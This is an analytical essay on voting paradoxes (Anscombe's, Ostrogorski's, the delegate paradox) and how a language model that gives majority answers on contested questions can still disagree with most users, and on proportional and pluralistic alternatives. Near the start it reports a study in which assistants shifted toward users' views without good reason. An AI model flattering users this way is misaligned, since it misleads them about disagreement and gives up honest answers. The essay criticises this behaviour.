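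Users who ask several questions will see how often the model agrees with them, but the paradox affects even those who ask only one. If each of the five asks about one of the three issues at random, the model is certain to agree with Ivan and Julia but has only a one-in-three chance of agreeing with each of Farid, Grace and Hana.

Users could avoid it if the model changed its answers to suit them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes assistants do this. In their small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for changing their position. If a model told Farid that voting should be compulsory and told Ivan the opposite, both would be satisfied. But it would no longer be taking the majority view, and neither would learn that other people disagree.

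No rival package is stable either, since whenever the majority profile loses a package vote, every other profile loses one too. This is a good reason not to replace the majority's answers with whichever rival beats them first. But it doesn't show that the majority profile represents people, because that profile has still lost a vote.

The reply also applies only to package votes. Another standard is that most people agree with most of the answers. In Farid's group, Yes, Yes, No meets this standard, although it would lose a package vote to Yes, Yes, Yes. A developer might reasonably prefer either set of answers, depending on which kind of representation matters more.

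### Issue by issue or on the whole?

Political scientists disagree in a similar way about how to judge legislators. One approach compares a legislator with the public on each issue separately. Another uses each person's answers on many issues to give them an *ideology score*, which is a position on a single left-right scale, and then compares the scores.

Broockman argues that ideology scores measure how consistently people take one side, not what they want. Someone with an extreme left-wing view on one issue and an extreme right-wing view on another gets a score in the middle, while a politician who is mildly conservative on both gets an extreme score. In his survey, people with moderate scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies.

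Ahler and Broockman describe the *delegate paradox*, in which a politician who follows every majority appears more extreme than the people who make up those majorities. Their example uses five bills from 2009 and five constituents of Adam Schiff, a Democrat in the House of Representatives. Three of the constituents took the liberal side on four bills and the other two took it on three. A majority took the liberal side on each bill, and Schiff did so on all five. His votes match 72% of the constituents' answers, the highest possible figure, yet his record is more liberal than any of theirs.

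A more moderate politician, who differed from Schiff only by opposing the economic stimulus, would have a score closer to the constituents' average. But the positions in the example show that such a politician would match only 68% of their answers. (Ahler and Broockman print 64%, apparently by mistake.)

The delegate paradox differs from Anscombe's because all five constituents agree with Schiff on at least three of the five bills, and no other set of votes would beat his in a package vote. He looks unrepresentative only because the ideology score leaves out *which* issues people take the liberal side on. A package vote reflects this, so Ahler and Broockman's criticism of judging politicians by an overall score doesn't count against Anscombe's or Ostrogorski's paradox.

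Their own measure also doesn't replace a count of the people who mostly agree, because mean issue agreement is the same in Farid's group and Ana's.

### The evidence about voters and politicians

To see whether Schiff's case was typical, Ahler and Broockman used six years of a large American survey, with 239,940 responses, that asked people how they would have voted on bills before Congress. They found that a House whose members all followed their districts' majorities on every bill would still look polarised. Real members, especially Republicans, were even more polarised, but they usually matched their constituents' answers better than less polarised members would have. Still, Democrats voted with their district's majority only 69% of the time on average, and Republicans only 52%.

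Ahler and Broockman also tested what voters want. They asked people 27 two-answer questions and, two months later, showed them pairs of invented politicians with positions on four of those issues. In one experiment, one politician agreed with the respondent on all four issues but had an ideology score far from the respondent's, while the other disagreed on all four but had a score close to the respondent's. Of the 132 respondents, 66.9% chose the politician who agreed with them. Showing people where both politicians stood on a left–right scale didn't make the one with the closer score more popular.

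This result supports the assumption behind package votes, that people prefer the package that matches more of their answers. But it was an easy test, since one politician matched every answer shown and the other matched none, and a third of people still chose the one who disagreed with them on everything listed. We can't conclude that someone would reliably prefer a model that matched eleven of their twenty answers to one that matched nine.

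More recent evidence also casts doubt on the appeal of centrist positions. Strength In Numbers (2026), a polling newsletter, reports on an experiment by Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which candidates gained only one to two percentage points by moving to the "elite middle" on issues. That fits the view that voters don't want centrism for its own sake. It could also mean that a candidate's positions have little effect on most people's votes, which would weaken any argument based on how people would choose between packages of positions.

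The main challenge comes from Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Moderates* that a mixture of liberal and conservative answers can come from a consistent, centrist outlook. For example, someone might oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Using surveys of more than 280,000 people, they sorted respondents into those whose answers fit a single left–right scale, those with genuine views that don't fit it, and those who seemed to answer at random. Most fitted the scale. They also estimated that moderates' votes in House elections were four to five times as responsive to the candidates' ideologies as those of liberals and conservatives.

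Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, object that this method exaggerates how many people fit the scale. It allows people on the scale to hold a wide range of positions, but assumes that everyone with genuine views off the scale shares roughly the same pattern of opinions. It might therefore place someone who is liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones off the scale, but count someone with the reverse opinions as a moderate on it. The method made this mistake in a simulation with two kinds of issue. The objection seems to me a strong criticism of the method's estimate that about three-quarters of voters fit the scale, but it leaves the true share unknown.

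Broockman's evidence comes from a survey that 515 people answered twice. The average correlation was 0.56 between a person's two answers on the same issue, but only 0.13 between answers on different issues. If people had a single underlying ideology and merely made mistakes when answering, the two figures should be similar. People therefore seem to have lasting opinions on particular issues that their general ideology doesn't explain.

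If everybody's answers followed exactly from their place on a single left–right scale, opinions would be single-switch, like the views about nationalisation, and neither paradox could occur. The majority profile would then represent the population in the first four senses in the table. Fowler and colleagues' model is less strict, because it allows people on the scale to give some answers that don't fit. If Broockman is right, many people hold their own mixtures of opinions, which makes the paradoxes possible but doesn't show that they occur.

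Both sides also take the population as given. Chicago Policy Review's *In Congress, Are Polarized Politics a Sign of Good Representation?* (2018) criticizes Ahler and Broockman for not discussing gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries for political advantage. A politician can follow the majority in a district drawn to have that majority. A developer who chooses which users to survey can similarly shape the answers of a model that takes the majority view. Ahler and Broockman acknowledge that a different list of bills might change their results, and that they didn't consider which issues matter most to voters.

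### What a developer could truthfully claim

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by saying exactly what the model matches. For example, Barmettler's Swiss study supports the claim that "GPT-5.4 gave the winning answer in 47 of these 48 Swiss referenda". That claim specifies the model, the questions and the population, and anyone can check it against the published results.

For a model that matches the majority on every question, the developer could add that "no other fixed set of Yes-or-No answers would match more of the votes cast on these questions". This also follows from the vote totals alone. The developer would be wise to report the average majority too, so that readers can tell whether the model matches 51% of the votes or 90%.

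To support the stronger claim that most people agree with the model on most of these questions, the developer needs individual people's answers, unless the totals are lopsided enough to rule the paradox out. Nurmi suggests that voting institutions often cope with paradoxes by revealing too little about people's preferences for anyone to detect one. A developer who publishes only the totals for each question would hide any paradox in the same way, perhaps unintentionally.

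To claim that "more people agree with this model than with that one", the developer needs the same individual answers and should name the other model. The claim doesn't extend to models the developer didn't test. If the developer wants to say that people would *choose* the model, they would do better to let people try both and ask which one they would choose.

The claim that the model speaks for the Swiss public is stronger than all of these. Even a perfect record on the 48 referenda wouldn't support it, because Swiss voters have never asked the model to speak for them and can't make it stop.

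## What could a model do instead?

A developer who finds that most users disagree with most of a model's answers could have the model give the minority's answer on a few issues, choose its answers at random, divide the issues among groups of users, or stop taking sides. The table shows how these options would work for five users and three questions. Farid, Grace and Hana each say Yes to only one question, a different one for each of them, while Ivan and Julia say Yes to all three. A user mostly agrees with the model if they both give the same answer to at least two questions.

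| What the model does | Agreement share: Farid, Grace, Hana | Agreement share: Ivan, Julia | Average | Users who mostly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's answers (Yes, Yes, Yes) | 33% each | 100% each | 60% | 2 |
| Gives one minority answer (Yes, Yes, No) | 67%, 67%, 0% | 67% each | 53% | 4 |
| Answers each question at random, in proportion to opinion | 47% each | 60% each | 52% | 2.6 on average |
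| Adopts all the answers of one random user | 47% each | 60% each | 52% | 1.4 on average |
| Shares out the issues by a proportional rule | 33% each | 100% each | 60% | 2 |
| Lets each user choose between Yes, Yes, Yes and No, No, No | 67% each | 100% each | 80% | 5 |
| Repeats each user's own answers | 100% each | 100% each | 100% | 5 |

### Giving the minority's answer on a few issues

If the model answers Yes, Yes, No, it matches users' answers eight times instead of nine, but four users mostly agree with it instead of two. Hana, whose only Yes was on the voting age, disagrees with it on all three issues.

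Switching a different answer would leave Farid or Grace with no matches instead. In this group, the developer can't choose a profile with majority support without leaving somebody with no matches. The majority profile, which lacks that support, gives everyone at least one match.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer proved that, for any *t* issues, some profile with majority support includes the majority's answers on at least (*t* + 1)/2 of them, rounded up. That is two answers out of three, six out of ten, or 26 out of 51.

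Constantinescu and Wattenhofer later gave a proof that we can follow using the example. They consider every profile that matches the majority on more than half of the issues. With three issues, there are four such profiles.

| Profile | Matches minus mismatches | Supporters minus opponents (A) | Majority answers minus minority answers (B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
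| Yes, Yes, No | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes, No, Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| No, Yes, Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 6 | | | 6 |

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer show that the two totals are always equal. The total of matches minus mismatches can't be negative, because on each issue more of these profiles give the majority's answer than the minority's. So the numbers in the last column can't all be negative, and some profile must have at least as many supporters as opponents.

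The guarantee cannot be made stronger. In the population of 101 people and 51 issues, 50 people say Yes to everything and the other 51 each say Yes to only one issue, a different one for each person. Only the first 50 people support a profile with 27 or more Yeses, so the best supported profile keeps only 26 of the majority's 51 answers. Because every vote in that population was 51 to 50, reversing the other 25 answers loses only 25 of the 2,601 matches between the majority's answers and individual people's answers, about 1%.

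Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also measure how many matches are lost by choosing a supported profile over the majority profile. With three issues, some supported profile always keeps at least five-sixths of the majority profile's matches. In Farid's group, the supported profile with the most matches keeps eight-ninths. Larger groups with the same structure come close to the five-sixths minimum. If 60 people divide equally between the views of Farid, Grace and Hana, and another 59 say Yes to everything, Yes wins each vote by 79 to 40. The supported profile with the most matches then keeps 198 of 237, or 84%.

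For more issues, they have only a range for the share that some supported profile is certain to keep. That share lies between 64% and 88% with nine issues and between 69% and 79% with 999. They suspect that the higher figures are correct.

A developer with a long list of issues also has to find such a profile. For an odd number of issues, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's simplest method draws one random profile for each possible number of majority answers, from just over half to all of them. It counts the votes for each profile and repeats the process until one wins. On average this takes a manageable number of rounds, and a slower method uses no randomness. But either method may find a profile that departs from the majority much more than necessary. It is NP-hard to decide whether any supported profile keeps even one more majority answer than the guaranteed number, so a developer might start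 with profiles that reverse only one, two or three of the majority's answers.

The support can also be fragile. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer describe a population with five people and five issues arranged in a circle, in which each person says Yes to a different set of three neighbouring issues. Everyone agrees with three of the majority's five answers. If a model gets any one of the five wrong, three people agree with only two of its answers and it loses majority support. In this population, any set of answers with majority support loses it when any one answer changes. Real populations are less regular, but a model that sometimes gives an answer its developer didn't intend may not keep the support that the developer calculated.

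My own main doubt about this remedy is that it makes the answer to one question depend on opinions about unrelated ones. Someone who asks only about the voting age gets the answer that most users reject, because of how users divide over assisted dying and compulsory voting. If the developer added a fourth question, the answer on the voting age might change back.

### Answering at random

A distributional model would answer Yes to each of the three questions 60% of the time. Farid wants Yes, No, No, so his expected agreement is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 47%, which is higher than 33% but still less than half. Ivan and Julia's expected agreement falls from 100% to 60%.

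A person's expected agreement with such a model is the share of the population that gives the same answer as she does, averaged over the questions, as if she discussed each question with a randomly chosen member of the public. The difference from a model that takes the majority view is greatest when votes are close. In the population of 101 people, the unhappy majority's agreement rises from 2% to almost 50%, and the average agreement hardly changes.

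A model that answers at random can still disagree with most people on most questions. On three questions, Farid has a 45% chance of agreeing with at least two of the model's answers. On a long list with the same pattern of opinion, luck would average out, and people in his position would nearly always disagree with slightly more than half of the answers.

The model could instead pick one person at random and adopt all of that person's answers. Everyone's expected agreement stays the same, because a randomly chosen person still has a 60% chance of saying Yes to each question. But if the model adopts Farid's answers, he agrees with all three and everybody else agrees with only one. If it adopts Ivan's, only he and Julia agree with most of them. The four profiles held in this group are exactly the four that lack majority support, so whoever the model picks, most users will disagree with most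 of its answers.

The advantage of adopting one person's whole profile is that the model never contradicts itself, provided that the person is consistent. In the earlier example, three people each reject a different one of higher spending, no tax rises and no extra borrowing. A model that answered each question separately, in proportion to opinion, would accept all three about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) and so contradict itself.

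*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for language models. The method trains several reward models, each representing a coherent point of view, and uses each to train a separate language model. It chooses the reward models and their weights so that, for any two replies, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first is close to the share of annotators who do. The system can draw one of the language models at random for each request. In the paper's experiments, a small set of reward models matched the division among annotators better than any single reward model could.

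However, the method uses only how annotators divide on each pair of replies, not which choices came from the same person. For Farid's group, giving 60% weight to a model that always answers Yes and 40% to one that always answers No would fit every vote perfectly, even though nobody in the group answers No to everything. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of views can produce the same divisions, and they aim for any mixture that fits. A developer would need individual people's answers to be sure of adopting a view that somebody holds.

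With either kind of randomness, two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers. If the model draws again for every request, it will also give contradictory answers within a conversation. If it draws only once, before its release, every user gets the same person's opinions. Drawing once per conversation avoids both problems, but a user who asks again the next day may get a different answer.

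### Sharing out the issues

If a group of friends goes out every Friday, and 60% always prefer the cinema while 40% always prefer a restaurant, going to the cinema every week seems unfair. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study rules that would send them to the restaurant about 40% of the time. By their standard, a group that agrees on every question should get its way on a share of the questions at least equal to its share of the voters. A group that agrees on only some questions is entitled to proportionately less.

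One such rule comes from Lars Edvard Phragmén's method for electing members of the Swedish parliament, which he proposed in 1894. Each decision creates a burden of one unit, and the people who agree with the decision carry it between them. The rule works through the questions in order:

1. For each possible answer, spread one new unit over the people who want that answer, on top of the burdens they already carry, so that the highest resulting total is as low as possible.
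2. Give the answer whose highest total is lower.
3. Record the new burdens and go on to the next question.

People who have often had their way carry heavy burdens, so they gradually lose influence. The lower total decides the answer. The table shows the totals for Farid's group and for the two-camp population, in which three people always say Yes and two always say No.

| Question | Two camps: Yes | Two camps: No | Farid's group: Yes | Farid's group: No |
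|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.33** | 0.50 | **0.33** | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | **0.50** | **0.56** | 0.67 |
| 3 | **0.67** | 1.00 | **0.70** | 0.94 |

The rule works as intended for the two camps: the larger camp gets its way on two questions and the smaller camp on one, whereas issue-by-issue majorities would give the smaller camp nothing. But Farid's group still gets Yes on all three questions. Ivan and Julia already carry a burden after the first question and Grace doesn't, so she takes on more than half of the burden of a second Yes. Hana does the same on the third question.

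The rule doesn't help here because it only guarantees answers to groups that agree. Ivan and Julia are 40% of the users and agree on everything, so the rule entitles them to one answer out of three, but they already have all three. Any two of Farid, Grace and Hana agree on only one question, which isn't enough to entitle them to any answer. The rule protects a united minority from a united majority, but in Anscombe's paradox the united minority may already be winning.

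*Proportional approval voting*, or PAV, compares complete profiles instead of taking the questions in order. For each person, a profile gets 1 point for the first answer that matches theirs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. In Farid's group, Yes, Yes, Yes scores 6.67 points and Yes, Yes, No scores 6, so PAV also chooses the majority's answers.

PAV does depart from the majority answers when the list is longer. Suppose there are fifteen questions, and each of the three patterns of answers in Farid's group occurs on five of them. PAV then answers Yes twelve times and No three times. Farid, Grace and Hana each agree with six answers instead of five, and Ivan and Julia each agree with twelve instead of fifteen. That is fairer, but three of the five users still disagree with most of the answers.

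With Phragmén's rule, the answer to a question can depend on when it is asked. On the same fifteen questions, the rule answers Yes every time if the three patterns alternate. If the five questions with Farid's pattern come first, it answers No to the second of them. PAV avoids this problem, but it needs everyone's answers to the whole list in advance, and finding the best profile can take a computer a very long time.

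Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where voters had decided on many offices and ballot measures. Their data from Shasta County, for example, covered 41 voting districts, with an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters each. Of all the rules, taking the most popular choice in each contest left voters the least equally satisfied and was worst for the least satisfied quarter of them. PAV spread agreement more equally, and average agreement was almost as high. Chandak and colleagues didn't report how many voters agreed with more than half of the decisions, so these results don't show whether Anscombe's paradox occurred or whether PAV would have removed it.

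Chandak and colleagues also tested moral judgements, using data from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), each session presents 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and it must harm one of two groups. By then, about 1.3 million people had made over 18 million choices. One proposal is to estimate each person's preferences from these choices and average them into a single set for the car to follow. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this kind of averaging in a simplified setting where everyone within a group has the same preferences. Chandak and colleagues cite it for the criticism that averaging gives majorities too much weight.

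Chandak and colleagues trained a separate model for each country and let the models vote on new dilemmas. This proportional voting produced much fairer results than a single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country, unless the countries had very similar preferences. But each country's model predicted national opinion, so it can hide as much disagreement among individuals as a national poll does.

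Taking turns makes more sense for some decisions than for others. The friends who wanted a restaurant benefit from going there two Fridays out of five. But people may gain little from having a model agree with them on a fair share of issues. If a model supports assisted dying, for example, it is less clear what opponents gain when it makes up for this by agreeing with them about the voting age.

### Setting out the range of positions

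A model that describes both sides of each question gives no answers of its own, so most users can't disagree with it on most questions. Farid, Grace, Hana, Ivan and Julia would all find their own answers in its descriptions. It can also report how opinion divides ("about 60% of people favour this") without taking a side. This looks like the best remedy for ordinary conversation. But a user who wants a recommendation doesn't get one, and somebody must decide which positions to include.

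The second problem has its own literature. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options a society should regard as acceptable, given which ones each person finds acceptable and how she ranks them. The simplest rule accepts every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. The paper doesn't specify the share, but suggests that it might be 90% in some settings and only 40% in others.

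The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose each of the five users accepts only their own answer to each question. With a threshold of 40%, the model could present both answers to all three questions. With a threshold of 50%, it would drop every No and go back to giving the majority's answers.

Dong and colleagues also want to protect minorities, so they consider a rule that lets a fifth of the people block up to a fifth of the options, if they find those options unacceptable and rank them at the bottom. We can apply this rule to the eight possible profiles in Farid's group if each user accepts a profile that matches at least two of their answers. Hana alone can block Yes, Yes, No, because it is her last choice. Each of the four profiles with majority support is somebody's last choice, so the users block all four. The remaining four are the ones that users hold, and none has majority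 support. If the developer requires both majority support and protection for minorities, no profile is left.

Dong and colleagues' framework can produce an empty result, which here seems to give the developer a reason not to present any single package on these three questions as the group's view. Their preferred rule reduces the conflict by making a minority's power to block an option depend on how many people accept that option. They tested various rules on five datasets, including elections, moral dilemmas and ethical evaluations of AI, and found that rules that break one of their principles in theory also break it in practice. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies a similar veto to choosing one policy for an AI agent, and shows that at least one policy always remains if the agent may act partly at random.

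### Following the user, or declining

A model that adopts each user's perspective agrees with every user on every issue, so it scores higher than all the alternatives on any measure based on agreement. But its users would never learn from it that other people disagree with them, which is a good reason not to judge a model by agreement alone.

Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that an assistant instead say that a view is one among several, point out when the user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given a reason. An assistant could do all this and still help a user develop an argument from their own perspective. Farid would also learn that most people in his group want voting to stay voluntary.

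A developer could also offer a few fixed models and let people choose between them. Two are enough to remove Anscombe's paradox if they give opposite answers on every issue. With an odd number of issues, each person then agrees with one of the two models on more than half the issues. If the developer offers Farid's group one model that always says Yes and one that always says No, Farid, Grace and Hana can pick the No model and agree with it on two questions out of three, while Ivan and Julia pick the Yes model.

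This standard is easy to meet, and two opposite models would give users an exaggerated picture of how people disagree. A few models based on real combinations of opinion would probably suit users better. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest that a system could answer each request with whichever of its language models best fits the user's stated preference. They keep the number of models small, partly because a model tailored to each person could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

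The model could also decline to discuss contested questions. It would then disagree with nobody, but it would not help someone who wants to understand the arguments about assisted dying. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that refusing to engage is different from handling disagreement well. Declining is most reasonable when the model has already explained the main positions and a user presses for its own opinion.

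### When the model has to choose

These ways of avoiding a single view don't work when the model has to act. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed can't present the range of views on whom to protect, and doing nothing is also a choice. A language model faces a less dramatic version of this problem whenever a user asks it to do something controversial, because it must either help or refuse.

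Suppose the five users are asked whether a model should give gambling tips, write insults on request, and imitate a user's dead relative. Their opinions follow the same pattern as before. If the model does whatever the majority allows, it will do all three, although Farid, Grace and Hana each object to two of them. The developer could instead let each user switch these behaviours on or off. That is a good solution as long as the users care mainly about what the model does for them.

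It doesn't work if they also care about what the model does for other people. Hana may object to the insults because she will receive them. The developer then has to choose one rule for everybody, which could be the majority's answers, a supported profile near them, a proportional rule or a lottery. Even a model that only describes positions depends on shared rules, because each decision to include or leave out a view is a Yes-or-No issue. If the developer settles those decisions by majority, most people could disagree with most of them.

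The majority's answers are a sensible starting point for a shared rule because they match more individual opinions than any other set. A lottery is hard to defend for a rule that people need to predict, and a proportional rule may change nothing, as in Farid's group. A developer who has each person's answers can check whether most people disagree with most of the majority's decisions and, if so, consider a nearby supported profile. In this example, forbidding the imitation of dead relatives would give four of the five users the rule they want on two of the three questions. The fifth, Hana, would get the opposite of what she wants on all three, because the model would give gambling tips and write insults but refuse to imitate dead relatives.
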